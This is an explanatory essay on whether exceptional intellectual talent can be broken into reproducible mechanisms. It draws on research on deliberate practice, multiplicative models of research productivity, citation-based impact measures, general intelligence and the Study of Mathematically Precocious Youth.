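# Can exceptional human talent be broken down into mechanisms that can be reproduced?

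## What it means to break talent into mechanisms

Exceptional performance is achievement at the far upper end of a field, such as the work of a Nobel laureate or the play of a top-ten chess player. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) recount in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* that people first explained it by divine intervention, the stars or special organs in the body, and later by inherited ability. Psychologists have since measured how outstanding people differ from others, and since the 1950s computer scientists have written programs meant to do some of the same work. The question behind both efforts is whether outstanding intellectual performance, especially that of leading researchers, consists of parts that someone can identify, explain and reproduce in another person or a machine.

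Some exceptional feats can already be broken down into mechanisms that can be reproduced. In the late 1970s the psychologists William Chase and Anders Ericsson had a student, Steve Faloon, practice repeating strings of random digits. Ericsson describes him in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* as a thoroughly typical undergraduate, and he started with an ordinary span of 7 digits. He reached 38 after about six months and 70 a year later, according to Chase and Ericsson (1979). *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) reports a span of 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. Faloon was a runner and remembered groups of digits as running times. Other people could learn this kind of method too. In *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory*, two young adults with average spans took a course based on Chase and Ericsson's theory and learned to repeat 80 to 90 digits.

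Albert Einstein completed general relativity, his theory of gravity, in 1915. Historians have his notebooks and letters, and physics students learn the theory every year, but no one has written down a comparable procedure that would take another able physicist from the physics of 1907 to the same result.

Talent is whatever in a person makes exceptional performance more likely, whether innate or acquired. A mechanism is a set of parts and operations that produces a performance and can be described step by step. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), who were programming computers to solve problems that people find hard, held a strict version of this idea. They thought that explaining a piece of behaviour meant supplying a program of elementary information processes that generates it. Such a program makes predictions that can turn out wrong, such as which of a series of mathematical problems a person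 will solve. It describes only one individual in one class of situations, so a program for Faloon's digit span would not cover his memory in general.

Ericsson and colleagues distinguish experts, who have mastered the existing knowledge and techniques of a field, from eminent people, who have also gone beyond what earlier eminent people achieved. A teacher can show a student how to become an expert because the target already exists. The distinction matters for research because a discovery has no existing target, so it is much less clear what training would aim at.

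### Explaining differences, explaining a person, and rebuilding

Discussions of talent often mix up three questions: why some people do better than others, how any one of them does it, and whether anyone could build the ability again. Most of the research addresses the first question, using measures such as standard deviations and correlations. The standard deviation (SD) is roughly the typical distance from a group's average, and is the usual unit for how far a person is from that average. A correlation measures how closely two quantities go together, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement), and is negative when one falls as the other rises. Its square, the variance explained, is the share of the differences between people that is associated with differences in some factor. Ericsson and colleagues cite a review of scientists, engineers and doctors who had completed their training,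 in which ability measures correlated at only about 0.2 with success at work. Ability therefore explained about 4% of the variance (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04).

Even if ability explains only 4% of the variance among scientists, each scientist's work may depend heavily on it. Suppose twenty students all learn Faloon's code and practise it for the same number of hours. Ten sleep well before the test and recall 84 digits each, and the other ten sleep badly and recall 76. The average is 80 and every score is 4 digits from it, so the SD is 4. Sleep explains 100% of the variance, and the code explains none of it because everyone has the code. Yet without the code, all twenty would recall only about 7 digits.

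If we replace the ten tired students with ten rested ones who never learned the code and recall 7 digits each, the code explains all of the variance and sleep explains none, though the code works exactly as before. Variance explained depends on who is in the group and how much they differ. This is also true of the 4% for trained professionals. People who finish a demanding education have mostly been selected for ability already, so they differ less in it than the general population does. Ericsson and colleagues also report an analysis of jobs in general that corrected for such narrowed ranges and for unreliable measures of performance. It put the correlation between cognitive ability and early job performance at 0.5, or 25% of the variance. We can't learn from either number how an able scientist solves a problem.

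Conversely, a complete account of how Faloon recalls 79 digits would not explain why he persisted through 230 hours of practice when most people would have quit.

Reproducing a performance means getting equally good results by any method, while reproducing the mechanism means getting them by the same internal steps as the person. A text file that stores 80 digits and returns them without error reproduces Faloon's performance but none of his mechanism. The two students who took the memory course came much closer to the mechanism, because the course taught them components of the skill that earlier studies of memory experts had identified.

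*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) distinguishes state descriptions, or blueprints, from process descriptions, or recipes. Defining a circle as the set of points equidistant from a given point gives a blueprint, which lets a person recognise a circle. "Fix one arm of a compass and rotate the other" is a recipe, which lets a person make one. Many recipes can satisfy one blueprint (tracing round a cup also works). Much of what people write about great scientists is blueprint, such as that they are original, see what others miss, and choose important problems. All of that may be true, but it doesn't tell a reader how to do the same.

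The difference between reproducing a performance and reproducing the mechanism behind it matters for machines. A language model is an AI system that developers train to predict text, then to follow instructions and solve problems. A research agent is a language model with the tools and time to carry out research steps by itself. If a research agent made a Nobel-level discovery, it would have reproduced the performance, but its internal steps might or might not resemble a physicist's. That wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted the discovery, but it would to anyone who hoped to teach the skill to students or to use experience with people to judge where the machine was likely to fail.

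These distinctions suggest three tests for any proposed component of talent: whether it differs measurably between the best and the rest, whether there is a step-by-step account of how it works, and whether anyone has reproduced it. Digit recall passes all three. Height in basketball passes the first two but fails the third. Elite players are measurably taller and the advantage needs little explanation, but no training programme adds 20 centimetres. Einstein's case fails the first test. His results plainly differed from those of his contemporaries, but nobody measured which component of his thinking differed or by how much.

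### Inheritance, rules, search and practice

Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who began the statistical study of exceptional talent, explained it mainly by inheritance. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), he claimed that people inherit natural abilities under the same limitations as physical features. He treated high reputation as a fairly accurate test of high ability and examined the relatives of English judges, statesmen, commanders, scientists, poets and others, including oarsmen and wrestlers as a comparison for physical gifts. He found that eminent men were more likely to have eminent close relatives than eminent distant ones.

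That pattern is what inheritance would produce. It is also what one would expect if judges' sons got better schooling and better introductions than other boys, and family records of this kind cannot separate the two. Galton's evidence in any case concerns differences between people, and he had no account of how a gifted mind works. His proposal for producing more talent did not require one. He compared it to breeding dogs and horses, where a breeder can obtain faster animals without understanding how running works. (He later named this programme eugenics.)

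In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant defined genius as a talent for producing something for which no definite rule can be given. A genius does not know how his ideas came to him, so he cannot teach others a method for having similar ones. But Kant restricted genius to fine art. He thought Homer could not show how his ideas came together in his mind, whereas Newton could explain to others every step from elementary geometry to his greatest discoveries. Kant therefore concluded that in science the greatest inventor differs only in degree from the hardest-working apprentice.

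On this view, scientific talent should be easier to break down than artistic talent. According to *Kant's Conception of Genius and the Boundary between Art and Science*, the idea that scientists make discoveries by following a rule-governed procedure is central to Kant's distinction. This idea seems to be the weak point. The steps a reader can follow in Newton's *Principia* justify the result, but Newton need not have found it that way. Kant half concedes this when he remarks on how great a mind the discovery took. Similarly, anyone with the mathematics can learn why general relativity holds, but very few of those who learn it go on to find another theory like it.

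Newell, Shaw and Simon denied that finding was special. They proposed that creative thinking is a particular kind of problem solving, marked by features such as a novel and valuable product, unconventional thinking and high persistence. Newell and Simon's 1959 report for the RAND Corporation, *The Processes of Creative Thinking*, belongs to this line of work. By 1962 Simon was saying that human problem solving, including the most insightful, involves "nothing more than varying mixtures of trial and error and selectivity".

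Simon's example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who tries combinations blindly can expect to test about half of the 100¹⁰ possibilities, or 50 billion billion. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he can set the dials one at a time, and the expected number of trials falls to 10 × 50 = 500. The only change is that the thief now gets information along the way. In real problems, Simon says, this information comes from signs of progress during the search and from experience with similar problems. On this account, a great scientist searches the same way as everyone else but has better clues about where to look.

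This proposal about mechanism is far more specific than anything in Galton or Kant. In 1962 the evidence for it came from proofs, puzzles, chess, investment decisions and assembly-line balancing, where the goal is mostly clear from the start, so extending it to the most insightful thinking was speculative.

Ericsson and colleagues argued that expert performance results from deliberate practice, which is effortful training designed to improve performance, kept up for at least ten years. The only innate characteristics they gave a role were general levels of activity and emotionality, which might affect how much a person practises. Ericsson and Charness (1994), in *Expert Performance*, added that practice can build skills that get round basic limits on working memory, as Faloon's did. The 1993 paper called the framework "a sufficient account" of the nature and scarcity of exceptional performance.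 David Hambrick and colleagues rejected that claim in *Deliberate practice*, arguing that practice does not suffice to explain individual differences in the two most widely studied domains. A later review, *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, takes up the view that many factors contribute to expertise.

Part of this disagreement comes from the same confusion as in the example of the sleeping students. Evidence that practice leaves much of the variance unexplained counts against practice as a full explanation of why people differ, but practice could still have built the skills experts use. Ericsson invited the objection, though, by also claiming to explain why exceptional skill is rare.

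### When the parts come apart and when they do not

To learn about the whole by studying these components one at a time, a researcher needs them to be fairly independent. Simon called a system with this property nearly decomposable. The interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible, so each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends only on their aggregate behavior in the long run.

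He illustrated this with a building that loses no heat to the outside. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. In his table of heat flows, the coefficient is 100 between neighbouring cubicles in the same room, and 1 or 2 between cubicles in different rooms where there is any flow. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room evens out within hours, almost regardless of its neighbours, while the building as a whole takes days. After the first few hours, an observer needs only one thermometer per room to describe the entire system.

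Simon gave a reason to expect such structure in many systems. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each, and who each have a 1% chance of being interrupted whenever they add a part. The first must finish a watch in a single run or start again, and he succeeds in about 44 attempts per million. The second builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten units into a larger one, so he loses little when interrupted. Simon estimated that the first needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Complex things that evolve should therefore tend to consist of stable subassemblies. Simon did not take the 4,000 figure seriously, and his argument shows only what is likely for evolved systems in general, not that scientific talent has this form.

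Near-decomposability fails when the parts interact strongly. Suppose that no dial on the safe clicks until the other nine are also correct. The thief learns nothing until the door opens, and he is back to 50 billion billion trials. If talent were like that, good problem choice might be useless without the knowledge to exploit it, and measuring either one alone would reveal little about the two together. Galton's definition of natural ability, as quoted by Ericsson and colleagues, suggests this kind of interaction because it requires capacity, zeal and the power to do a great deal of laborious work, all in the same person.

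Some systems are only partly separable. Simon noticed that most industries in an economy deal closely with only a few others, while consumption has strong links to nearly all of them, and he thought his analysis could still work with one such exception. General reasoning ability might similarly affect all the other components of talent, while those stay fairly separate from each other. How separate the components look also depends on the time span. A person's ability and accumulated practice can look separate in an hour of laboratory testing, but over twenty years early promise may lead to earlier training and therefore more practice. Ericsson and colleagues considered this plausible but argued that parental support and circumstances probably matter more.

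A later commentary with the same title as Simon's paper, *The architecture of complexity*, points out that real complex systems contain connections that cut across the hierarchy, and that Simon could only hope these matter less than the rest. Simon also suggested that complex systems without a hierarchy may largely escape observation and understanding, because working out their behaviour would take more memory and calculation than people have. If so, researchers looking for the components of talent would tend to find the ones that separate easily, such as digit span, whether or not those mattered most in Einstein's case.

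## How unequal research output is and how its causes multiply

If the components of talent depend on one another, modest differences in each could produce enormous differences in results. Research output does vary enormously. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, found that some people published at least fifty times as fast as others. He noted that people differ much less in how fast they can run a mile or speak. Shockley was a physicist who won a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later, like Galton, promoted eugenics. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, used Shockley's figures for Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, where 161 men published 258 papers in four years and more than a third of the men published nothing.

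In 1926, the American statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, Lotka's law gives 25 with two, 11 with three and only one with ten. About 61% of authors would publish just once. Lotka's law is a power law, or Pareto distribution. This is a type of heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few cases are many times larger than the typical one.

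*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) tested whether the pattern holds across occupations. It compared the pattern with the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which most people are near the average and only about 1 in 740 is more than three standard deviations above it. For research, it counted the papers that 490,185 authors published in the top five journals of each of 54 fields between January 2000 and June 2009. The Pareto curve fitted better in all 54 fields. In agriculture, a normal curve predicts about 35 authors with more than 9.5 papers, but 460 had 10 or more. Entertainers showed a similar pattern. Of 3,313 Grammy nominees, 64 had more than ten nominations, while a normal curve predicts 5. For politicians, the Pareto curve fitted better in only 31 of 42 samples.

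Much of this gap may come from what O'Boyle and Aguinis chose to count. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) argued in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that the extreme departures from a normal curve may reflect the performance measures. They set seven conditions for a suitable measure, including that it reflect behaviour and combine many behaviours. A count of Grammy nominations looks weak by that standard, since other people decide who gets one and the number each year is limited.

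The research sample has problems too. It leaves out everyone who published nothing in the top journals, gives every co-author full credit, and treats a student who left after one paper the same as a professor who worked through the whole period. The normal curve also could not have fit well. The agricultural authors averaged 1.91 papers with an SD of 2.54, so a normal curve with those values would give about 23% of them a negative number of papers.

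But managers' ratings, the obvious alternative, have the opposite bias. O'Boyle and Aguinis excluded them because employers often tell raters to follow a bell curve, which produces a normal distribution however well the employees performed. The Los Alamos figures are better evidence because they include the men who published nothing and cover the same four years for everyone. Output was still very unequal, so I don't think the choice of sample can explain away the inequality in research, though it probably exaggerates inequality elsewhere.

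### Shockley's eight hurdles

Shockley suggested that publishing a paper means clearing a series of hurdles. The ecology blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers* lists eight. A researcher must think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, and judge when to stop and write it up. They must also write well enough, make use of criticism, be determined enough to submit the paper, and persist in making any changes the journal wants. In this model, a researcher's rate of publication is proportional to the product of their probabilities of clearing each hurdle.

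Suppose an ordinary researcher clears each of eight hurdles half the time. Then 1 in 2⁸, or 256, of their ideas will become a published paper. Someone who is 50% better at each step clears each hurdle three-quarters of the time and publishes about 26 of every 256 ideas, which is 1.5⁸, or about 25.6, times as many. To reach Shockley's fifty-fold difference, a person would need to be only about 63% better at each step.

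Multiplying many factors also tends to produce a particular shape. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors:

log(output) = log(f₁) + log(f₂) + … + log(f₈)

When many independent influences of similar size add together, their total approximately follows a bell curve. The causes of research output multiply, so their logarithms add, and the logarithm of output approximately follows a bell curve. Output itself therefore approximately follows a lognormal distribution, in which most people produce little and a few produce far more.

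Suppose 256 researchers each have an even chance of scoring 1.5 or 0.67 (1 divided by 1.5) on each of eight factors, and each researcher's output is the product of those scores. On average, one of them scores high on all eight and produces 25.6 units. Another eight produce 11.4 units each, and 28 produce 5.1 each. The middle researcher produces 1 unit, but the most productive researchers raise the average to 1.9. The top 37, about 14% of the group, account for just over half of all output. If the scores were added instead of multiplied, the best possible researcher would produce only 2.25 times as much as the worst.

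The example assumes that a person's score on one factor doesn't predict their scores on the others. If a single trait such as general reasoning ability raised several of these scores, people who were strong on all eight factors would be more common than 1 in 256, and output would be even more unequal.

### Adding, multiplying and taking the maximum

The factors could combine in ways other than multiplication. The table compares multiplication with two other rules for four made-up profiles, each with eight factors. A typical researcher scores 1 on every factor, and the sum is divided by eight so that a typical researcher's result is also 1.

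| Profile | Sum ÷ 8 | Product | Maximum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Typical researcher: 1 on all eight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All-rounder: 1.5 on all eight | 1.5 | 25.6 | 1.5 |
| Machine: 1.5 on seven, 0.01 on one | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| Specialist: 0.5 on seven, 5 on one | 1.06 | 0.04 | 5 |

Under the sum rule, the machine's weak factor lowers its total only a little, and it still beats a typical researcher. Anyone who judges AI systems by their average score across a set of tests is implicitly using this rule. Under the maximum rule, the weakness has no effect, and the machine is as good as the all-rounder.

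Under the product rule, the same machine produces about a sixth as much as a typical researcher. Improving its seven strong factors by 10% each would roughly double its output, to 0.33. Raising the weak factor to 1.5 would multiply its output by 150. A machine like this could improve steadily for years without being much use as an independent researcher, then become extremely productive when its developers fixed the last weakness. It could also be very useful before then if a person handled the weak step. Paired with a typical human, it would produce about 17 times as much as a typical researcher alone. A reader of the ecology post noted that human collaborators can offset each other's poor skills in the same way.

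The AI researcher Jason Wei defends something close to the maximum rule in *AI research is a max-performance domain*. He says a researcher can be world-class by being very good at only one part of the job. He has known important researchers who were terrible at presentations and office politics, and one who probably wouldn't pass a basic coding interview. He also thinks a researcher's career is judged by its best five works, so someone can have dozens of failed projects a year and still succeed. He contrasts research with defending in football, where one mistake can lose a match, and with playing a piano concerto, where the pianist has to play every part well.

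The ecology post concludes from Shockley's model that it is better to be moderately good at everything than great at some things and terrible at others, which is nearly the opposite of Wei's view. They disagree partly because Shockley's model concerns the number of papers, while Wei cares about the best ones. Most of the weaknesses in Wei's examples are also not among Shockley's hurdles. Being bad at office politics, for example, doesn't prevent a paper from succeeding the way failing to write it does. It seems plausible that the necessary steps multiply together within a project, while a career depends mainly on its best projects.

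Wei's examples also come from people who succeeded. Freethink's *Why Einstein is a “peerless genius” and Hawking is an “ordinary genius”* compares studies that look only at recognised geniuses to drug trials without a placebo. Wei's examples would not include researchers who failed because they couldn't code. Those who succeeded without being able to code may have had colleagues who could, in which case their work still required the skill.

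### A personal factor and luck

Counting publications gives a minor paper the same weight as a major discovery. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, therefore measured a paper's impact by its citations in the ten years after publication. Their main sample was 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years.

Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn published his prize-winning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. Most scientists published their most cited paper within about 20 years of their first, but the number of papers they published each year explains this. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each scientist's own papers,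 the most cited paper came at about the same times as in the real careers.

The finding is about the order of papers within a career, so it doesn't mean that success in science is all luck. One scientist's papers could still be consistently better than another's. Sinatra and colleagues tested whether luck could explain success with a model in which every paper draws its impact from the same distribution, whoever writes it. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *The Q-Factor*, describe this as a career driven by chance alone, in which scientists differ only in productivity. The model reproduced the random position of the best paper, but it wrongly predicted how that paper's citations rise with the number of papers a scientist publishes and how they relate to the citations of the scientist's other work.

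Their second model gives each scientist a constant personal factor, Q. The impact of a paper is

c = Q × p

where c is its citations after ten years and p is luck, drawn afresh for each paper from a distribution that is the same for everyone. Both vary lognormally. In natural logarithms, the variance (the square of the SD) is 0.93 for p and 0.21 for Q. A paper that is one SD luckier than average therefore gets about 2.6 times as many citations, while a scientist who is one SD above average in Q gets about 1.6 times as many on every paper.

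For a single paper, Q explains only about 18% of the variance in the logarithm of citations (0.21 out of 1.14). Over a career, good and bad luck partly cancel. If we average the logarithms over 20 papers, the variance due to luck falls to 0.93/20, or about 0.05, and Q explains about 82% of the variance in the average. In this model, luck therefore explains most of a given paper's success but not most of the differences between whole careers.

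A high Q also makes additional papers more valuable. A scientist with a Q of about 1.2 needs at least 100 papers for the best one to reach 30 citations on average. With the same number of papers, a scientist with a Q of 10 can expect the best one to reach 250. If both then published twice as much, the first scientist's best paper would gain only seven citations and the second's more than 50. Q was fairly stable over a career. For 95.1% of the 823 scientists with at least 50 papers, the difference in Q between the first and second halves of their careers was within the range expected from chance. Ranking scientists by Q identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations or number of papers.

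Sinatra and colleagues interpret Q as the ability to take advantage of available knowledge, but they calculate it from citations, essentially as a scientist's typical citation count on a logarithmic scale. Anything that raises citations to all of a scientist's papers by a similar proportion, such as a prestigious institution, a large field or good collaborators, will therefore raise Q. They checked that no single collaborator had much influence on Q, but they say its origin is unknown. The scientists they studied had survived decades of academic selection.

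The model describes scientists as choosing projects at random, but some could still be better than others at choosing problems. If a physicist consistently chose problems with twice the potential, the data would show a doubled Q and the same distribution of luck. Q passes the test of differing measurably between the best and the rest, but there is no step-by-step account of what produces it.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton had earlier proposed the equal-odds rule: a scientist's number of successful works is roughly proportional to their total number of works. If someone has 2 hits in 20 papers, we should expect about 20 in 200. Within a career, the rule fits well with the finding that the best paper's position is random. But the simplest version, which gives every scientist the same odds, does not fit the physicists, because their values of Q differ. More productive physicists also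 tended to have somewhat higher Q. Sinatra and colleagues call this association slight, but their estimates imply a correlation of about 0.34 between the logarithms of productivity and Q.

### Inequality without differences in ability

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described a different source of inequality, which he called the Matthew effect after the Gospel line that those who have will receive more. Recognition brings a scientist money, students and readers, which lead to more papers and more recognition. Shockley's explanations did not include this feedback, but several readers of the ecology post proposed it. The post's author replied that it might be the true explanation but that he hoped it was wrong, because he found the hurdles explanation more hopeful and useful.

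Feedback can create large differences between people who are exactly alike. Suppose two equally able researchers have published one paper each, and each one's chance of publishing the next paper equals their share of the papers so far. Whoever publishes the third paper has a two-thirds chance of publishing the fourth. By the time they have 100 papers between them, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely, so there is about a 20% chance that one of them has written at least 90. If each researcher always had a 50% chance of publishing the next paper, a split that uneven would almost never happen.

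Sinatra and colleagues found no detectable rise in citations to physicists' papers after their best one. This is evidence against one version of the Matthew effect, in which a famous paper leads readers to cite everything its author writes afterwards. But success could also lead scientists to publish more papers. Physicists whose best paper had at least 200 citations almost tripled their yearly output over their careers, while the least cited group increased theirs only modestly. Sinatra and colleagues raise the possibility that early success brought the highly cited group the resources to do so. An advantage that came before the first paper, such as a place in a famous laboratory, could also last for a whole career and look like a stable Q.

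Public recognition can differ even more from scientific impact. The project that Freethink describes covered nearly six million scientists and used 22 public lists of great physicists to identify those with a reputation for genius. As a group, the listed physicists were more productive than their peers, and 70% of them received more citations. Yet being highly cited was a worse predictor of who was on the lists than random guessing. At least four of Stephen Hawking's contemporaries had a comparable citation impact, including the cosmologist Renata Kallosh, who is almost unknown to the public. Einstein was one of the few who clearly exceeded his contemporaries in both productivity and impact. Research on talent that selects its subjects from a list of famous names will therefore partly measure fame.

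### What the shape of the distribution can reveal

If a researcher's productivity were the sum of many small, independent advantages, output across researchers would follow something close to a bell curve. Very unequal output is therefore some evidence against this simplest additive model. It is not evidence that the most productive people have some extraordinary ingredient, because eight ordinary advantages can produce the same inequality if they multiply.

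The shape of the distribution is much less informative about how many factors there are. Zener fitted Shockley's data with three factors instead of eight. He assumed that people are spread evenly on each factor from zero up to some maximum, so with n factors the most productive person produces 2ⁿ times the average. The Los Alamos average was 1.6 papers in four years, so three factors give a maximum of about 13, and the resulting curve matched the data closely. Eight such factors would give a maximum of about 410. This rules out eight factors on which people differ as much as Zener assumed, but eight on which they differ less can produce a similar spread to his three.

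Zener was especially pleased to get three factors, because he had long told students that research requires curiosity, the ability to learn and intellectual vigour. But any other three independent factors with the same spread would fit the curve equally well, so it isn't evidence for those qualities in particular.

It is hard to tell whether the data follow a lognormal or a power law, because the two can look alike over much of their range and differ mainly in the extreme tail, where there are few people. Gwern notes in *Leaky Pipelines* that people who propose power laws don't always compare them carefully with lognormals, which sometimes fit better. O'Boyle and Aguinis compared the Pareto curve, a power law, only with the normal curve, so their results can't show whether a lognormal would fit better.

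In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley are more optimistic about inferring a distribution's cause from its shape. They sort distributions of output into four categories and link each one to a different mechanism. For the lognormal, the mechanism is proportionate differentiation, in which output grows in proportion to what a person has already accumulated. This may be a good guide to where to look first, but Shockley's hurdles also produce a lognormal, without any accumulation. If a person's output grows by a random percentage each year, the yearly growth factors multiply just as the hurdles do, and the final distribution can be the same whether people differed in skill or only in luck.

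Other evidence could separate these explanations. Researchers could measure each hurdle separately and check whether their product predicts output better than their sum. They could compare applicants who narrowly won an early grant with those who narrowly missed it, since the two groups should be about equally able. They could also follow scientists who change institutions to see whether a high Q moves with the person or stays with the laboratory.

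## General reasoning ability and its genetic causes

General reasoning ability is the obvious candidate for a single trait that could help researchers over several of Shockley's hurdles at once. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. *How Executive Processes Explain the Overlap* describes this as one of the most replicated findings in intelligence research. General ability, or g, is the common factor behind these positive correlations.

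To extract g, a researcher gives many people a set of tests, calculates the correlation between each pair of tests, and looks for one factor that would account for all the correlations. In the simplest model, each score depends partly on g and partly on things specific to that test. A test's loading, λ, is its correlation with g, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

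r₁₂ = λ₁ × λ₂

Suppose tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and pattern puzzles all correlate with one another at 0.5. Each test then has a g loading of √0.5, or about 0.71, so g explains half of the variance in each test. A researcher can estimate a person's g with an average of their scores that gives more weight to tests with higher loadings.

The psychologist Charles Spearman thought that the tests correlate because they all measure one thing. Godfrey Thomson replied that they would also correlate if each pair of tests shared some mental processes. Suppose the three tests draw on 15 independent processes, all equally important. Vocabulary and arithmetic share five of them, arithmetic and puzzles share another five, and vocabulary and puzzles share the last five. Each test uses ten processes and shares half of them with each other test, so every correlation is again 0.5. The analysis produces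 the same g with the same loadings, even though no process is used in all three tests.

So g is a good summary of how people differ on tests, but its existence doesn't show that it measures a single process.

### What might produce g

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway developed Thomson's idea into process overlap theory. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that, in this theory, a test item usually requires several processes, some general and some specific to one kind of material, but no process is necessary for every item on every test. The general ones are mostly executive processes, which control attention and keep a person on task. They are used in far more tests than the specific ones, and they act as a bottleneck, so someone who keeps losing track of which rule they are testing will fail a pattern puzzle however well they can picture shapes.

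Much of the support comes from research on working memory, the limited system that holds information and works on it at the same time, as when someone multiplies 17 by 6 in their head. Working memory capacity correlates strongly with fluid intelligence, which is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports an experiment on which part of working memory matters. People took a difficult test of pattern puzzles while a second task occupied one part of the system. Their scores fell when the second task tied up the central executive, which directs attention, but not when it tied up the stores for sounds or images.

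This is stronger evidence about mechanism than a correlation would be, because the researchers interfered with a process and performance fell. But it doesn't show that people differ in reasoning because they differ in executive control. In the example of the sleeping students, everyone needed Faloon's code, yet the code explained none of the differences between them.

*In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (Frischkorn and von Bastian, 2021) reanalysed data on how people differ in three executive processes: inhibiting a response, shifting between tasks, and removing outdated information from working memory. The general factors in the data reflected processing speed, and slower people tended to reason moderately less well. Executive tasks may therefore predict reasoning partly because quick people do well on both.

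Speed could help directly, since a faster person can finish more steps before the earlier ones fade from memory. But speed is an incomplete explanation, because a reaction time is the total time of many operations and doesn't reveal which of them are fast or what they accomplish. Another candidate is the capacity to hold several elements in the right relation to each other. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports that tasks that measure this capacity predict fluid intelligence much better than tests of executive control. Psychologists have identified plausible components of g, but they don't yet agree on which matter most, and none of these accounts describes how a person solves a puzzle.

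### The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

The best-known evidence on very high ability comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Ordinary school tests can't distinguish between very able children, because nearly all of them score close to the maximum. Stanley's team therefore gave the SAT, an American university entrance exam, to 12- and 13-year-olds who had scored in about the top 3% on such tests, four or five years earlier than usual. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) reports that these children's scores were spread out like those of high school students. Few of the children had studied algebra, so they had to reason their way through much of the mathematics section.

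The scores predicted how fast the children could learn. Children who scored at least 500 on either section, about 1 in 200 of their age group, could cover a full high school course in a three-week summer programme. Those who scored at least 700, about 1 in 10,000, could cover at least twice as much.

By age 33, about 25% of the participants chosen as the top 1 in 100 had a doctorate, counting law and medical degrees. So did more than 30% of those chosen as the top 1 in 200 and more than 50% of those chosen as the top 1 in 10,000, compared with about 1% of all Americans. The team recruited these groups over ten years, so some of the increase could reflect changes over that period. For this reason, the team also compared people within the top 1%.

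One such comparison divided 2,385 participants into quarters by their mathematics score at 13 and looked at their careers at least 25 years later. The top quarter had 6.1 times the bottom quarter's odds of holding a patent and 5.9 times the odds of a publication in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). For a STEM doctorate the ratio was 18.2, and for tenure in a STEM field at a top-50 university it was 7.7. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 3% of the bottom quarter held a patent, a ratio of 6.1 would put the top quarter at about 16%.)

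In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) tested whether high scorers achieved more simply because they got into better programmes and earned better credentials. They compared people whose highest degree was at the same level. Among 1,586 participants, the share with a patent or a scientific publication still rose with the early score among those with bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates alike.

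SMPY also surveyed 714 first- and second-year graduate students at top American STEM departments. In their mid-thirties, they held tenure-track posts at top-50 universities at about the same rate as the participants who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 at age 12. The test at age 12 therefore identified future academics about as well as admission to an elite doctoral programme did ten years later. More of the graduate students held patents (26.6% against 14.5%), which is unsurprising since their departments had chosen them for technical fields.

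### Does ability stop mattering above a threshold?

Many people believe that ability matters only up to a certain point, often put at an IQ of about 120, and that beyond it success depends entirely on motivation, creativity or luck. In 2005, 79 university administrators and scientists signed a letter to *Science* saying there was little evidence that people with the very highest test scores are likely to have more successful scientific careers. "Too many other factors are involved," they wrote.

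A well-known anecdote supports the idea of a threshold. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman tested California schoolchildren to select gifted ones for a long-term study. His team tested and rejected two boys who later won Nobel Prizes in physics, Luis Alvarez and the same William Shockley who counted his colleagues' papers. Lubinski and Benbow reply that Terman's test was highly verbal and that a test of mathematical reasoning would undoubtedly have identified both. They can't know that, but it is a reasonable guess, and it makes the two cases better evidence of a flaw in Terman's test than of a threshold.

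In *Intellectual Precocity* (2021), Lubinski and Benbow argue that earlier studies seemed to find a threshold because of their design. If a test is too easy, everyone in the top 1% gets about the same score, so the scores can't predict differences in their achievement. A study also needs a large sample, outcomes that few people reach, and decades of follow-up. SMPY had all of these and found that the top quarter of the top 1% outperformed the bottom quarter on every rare outcome the paper lists, including doctorates, patents, publications and high incomes.

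SMPY's *Principal Publications on Key Topics* (2022) lists five papers under the heading "Ability Threshold Hypothesis: Falsified", and Benbow is an author of all five, which is a reason for caution. However, *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* reports that findings within the top 1% also hold in random samples of gifted people.

A score at 13 also reflects more than reasoning ability. A child who already loves mathematics will probably score higher and be more likely to choose a mathematical career. That may be why the ratio was 18.2 for STEM doctorates but only 2.7 for doctorates of any kind. The score seems to have predicted which field people entered as well as how far they got.

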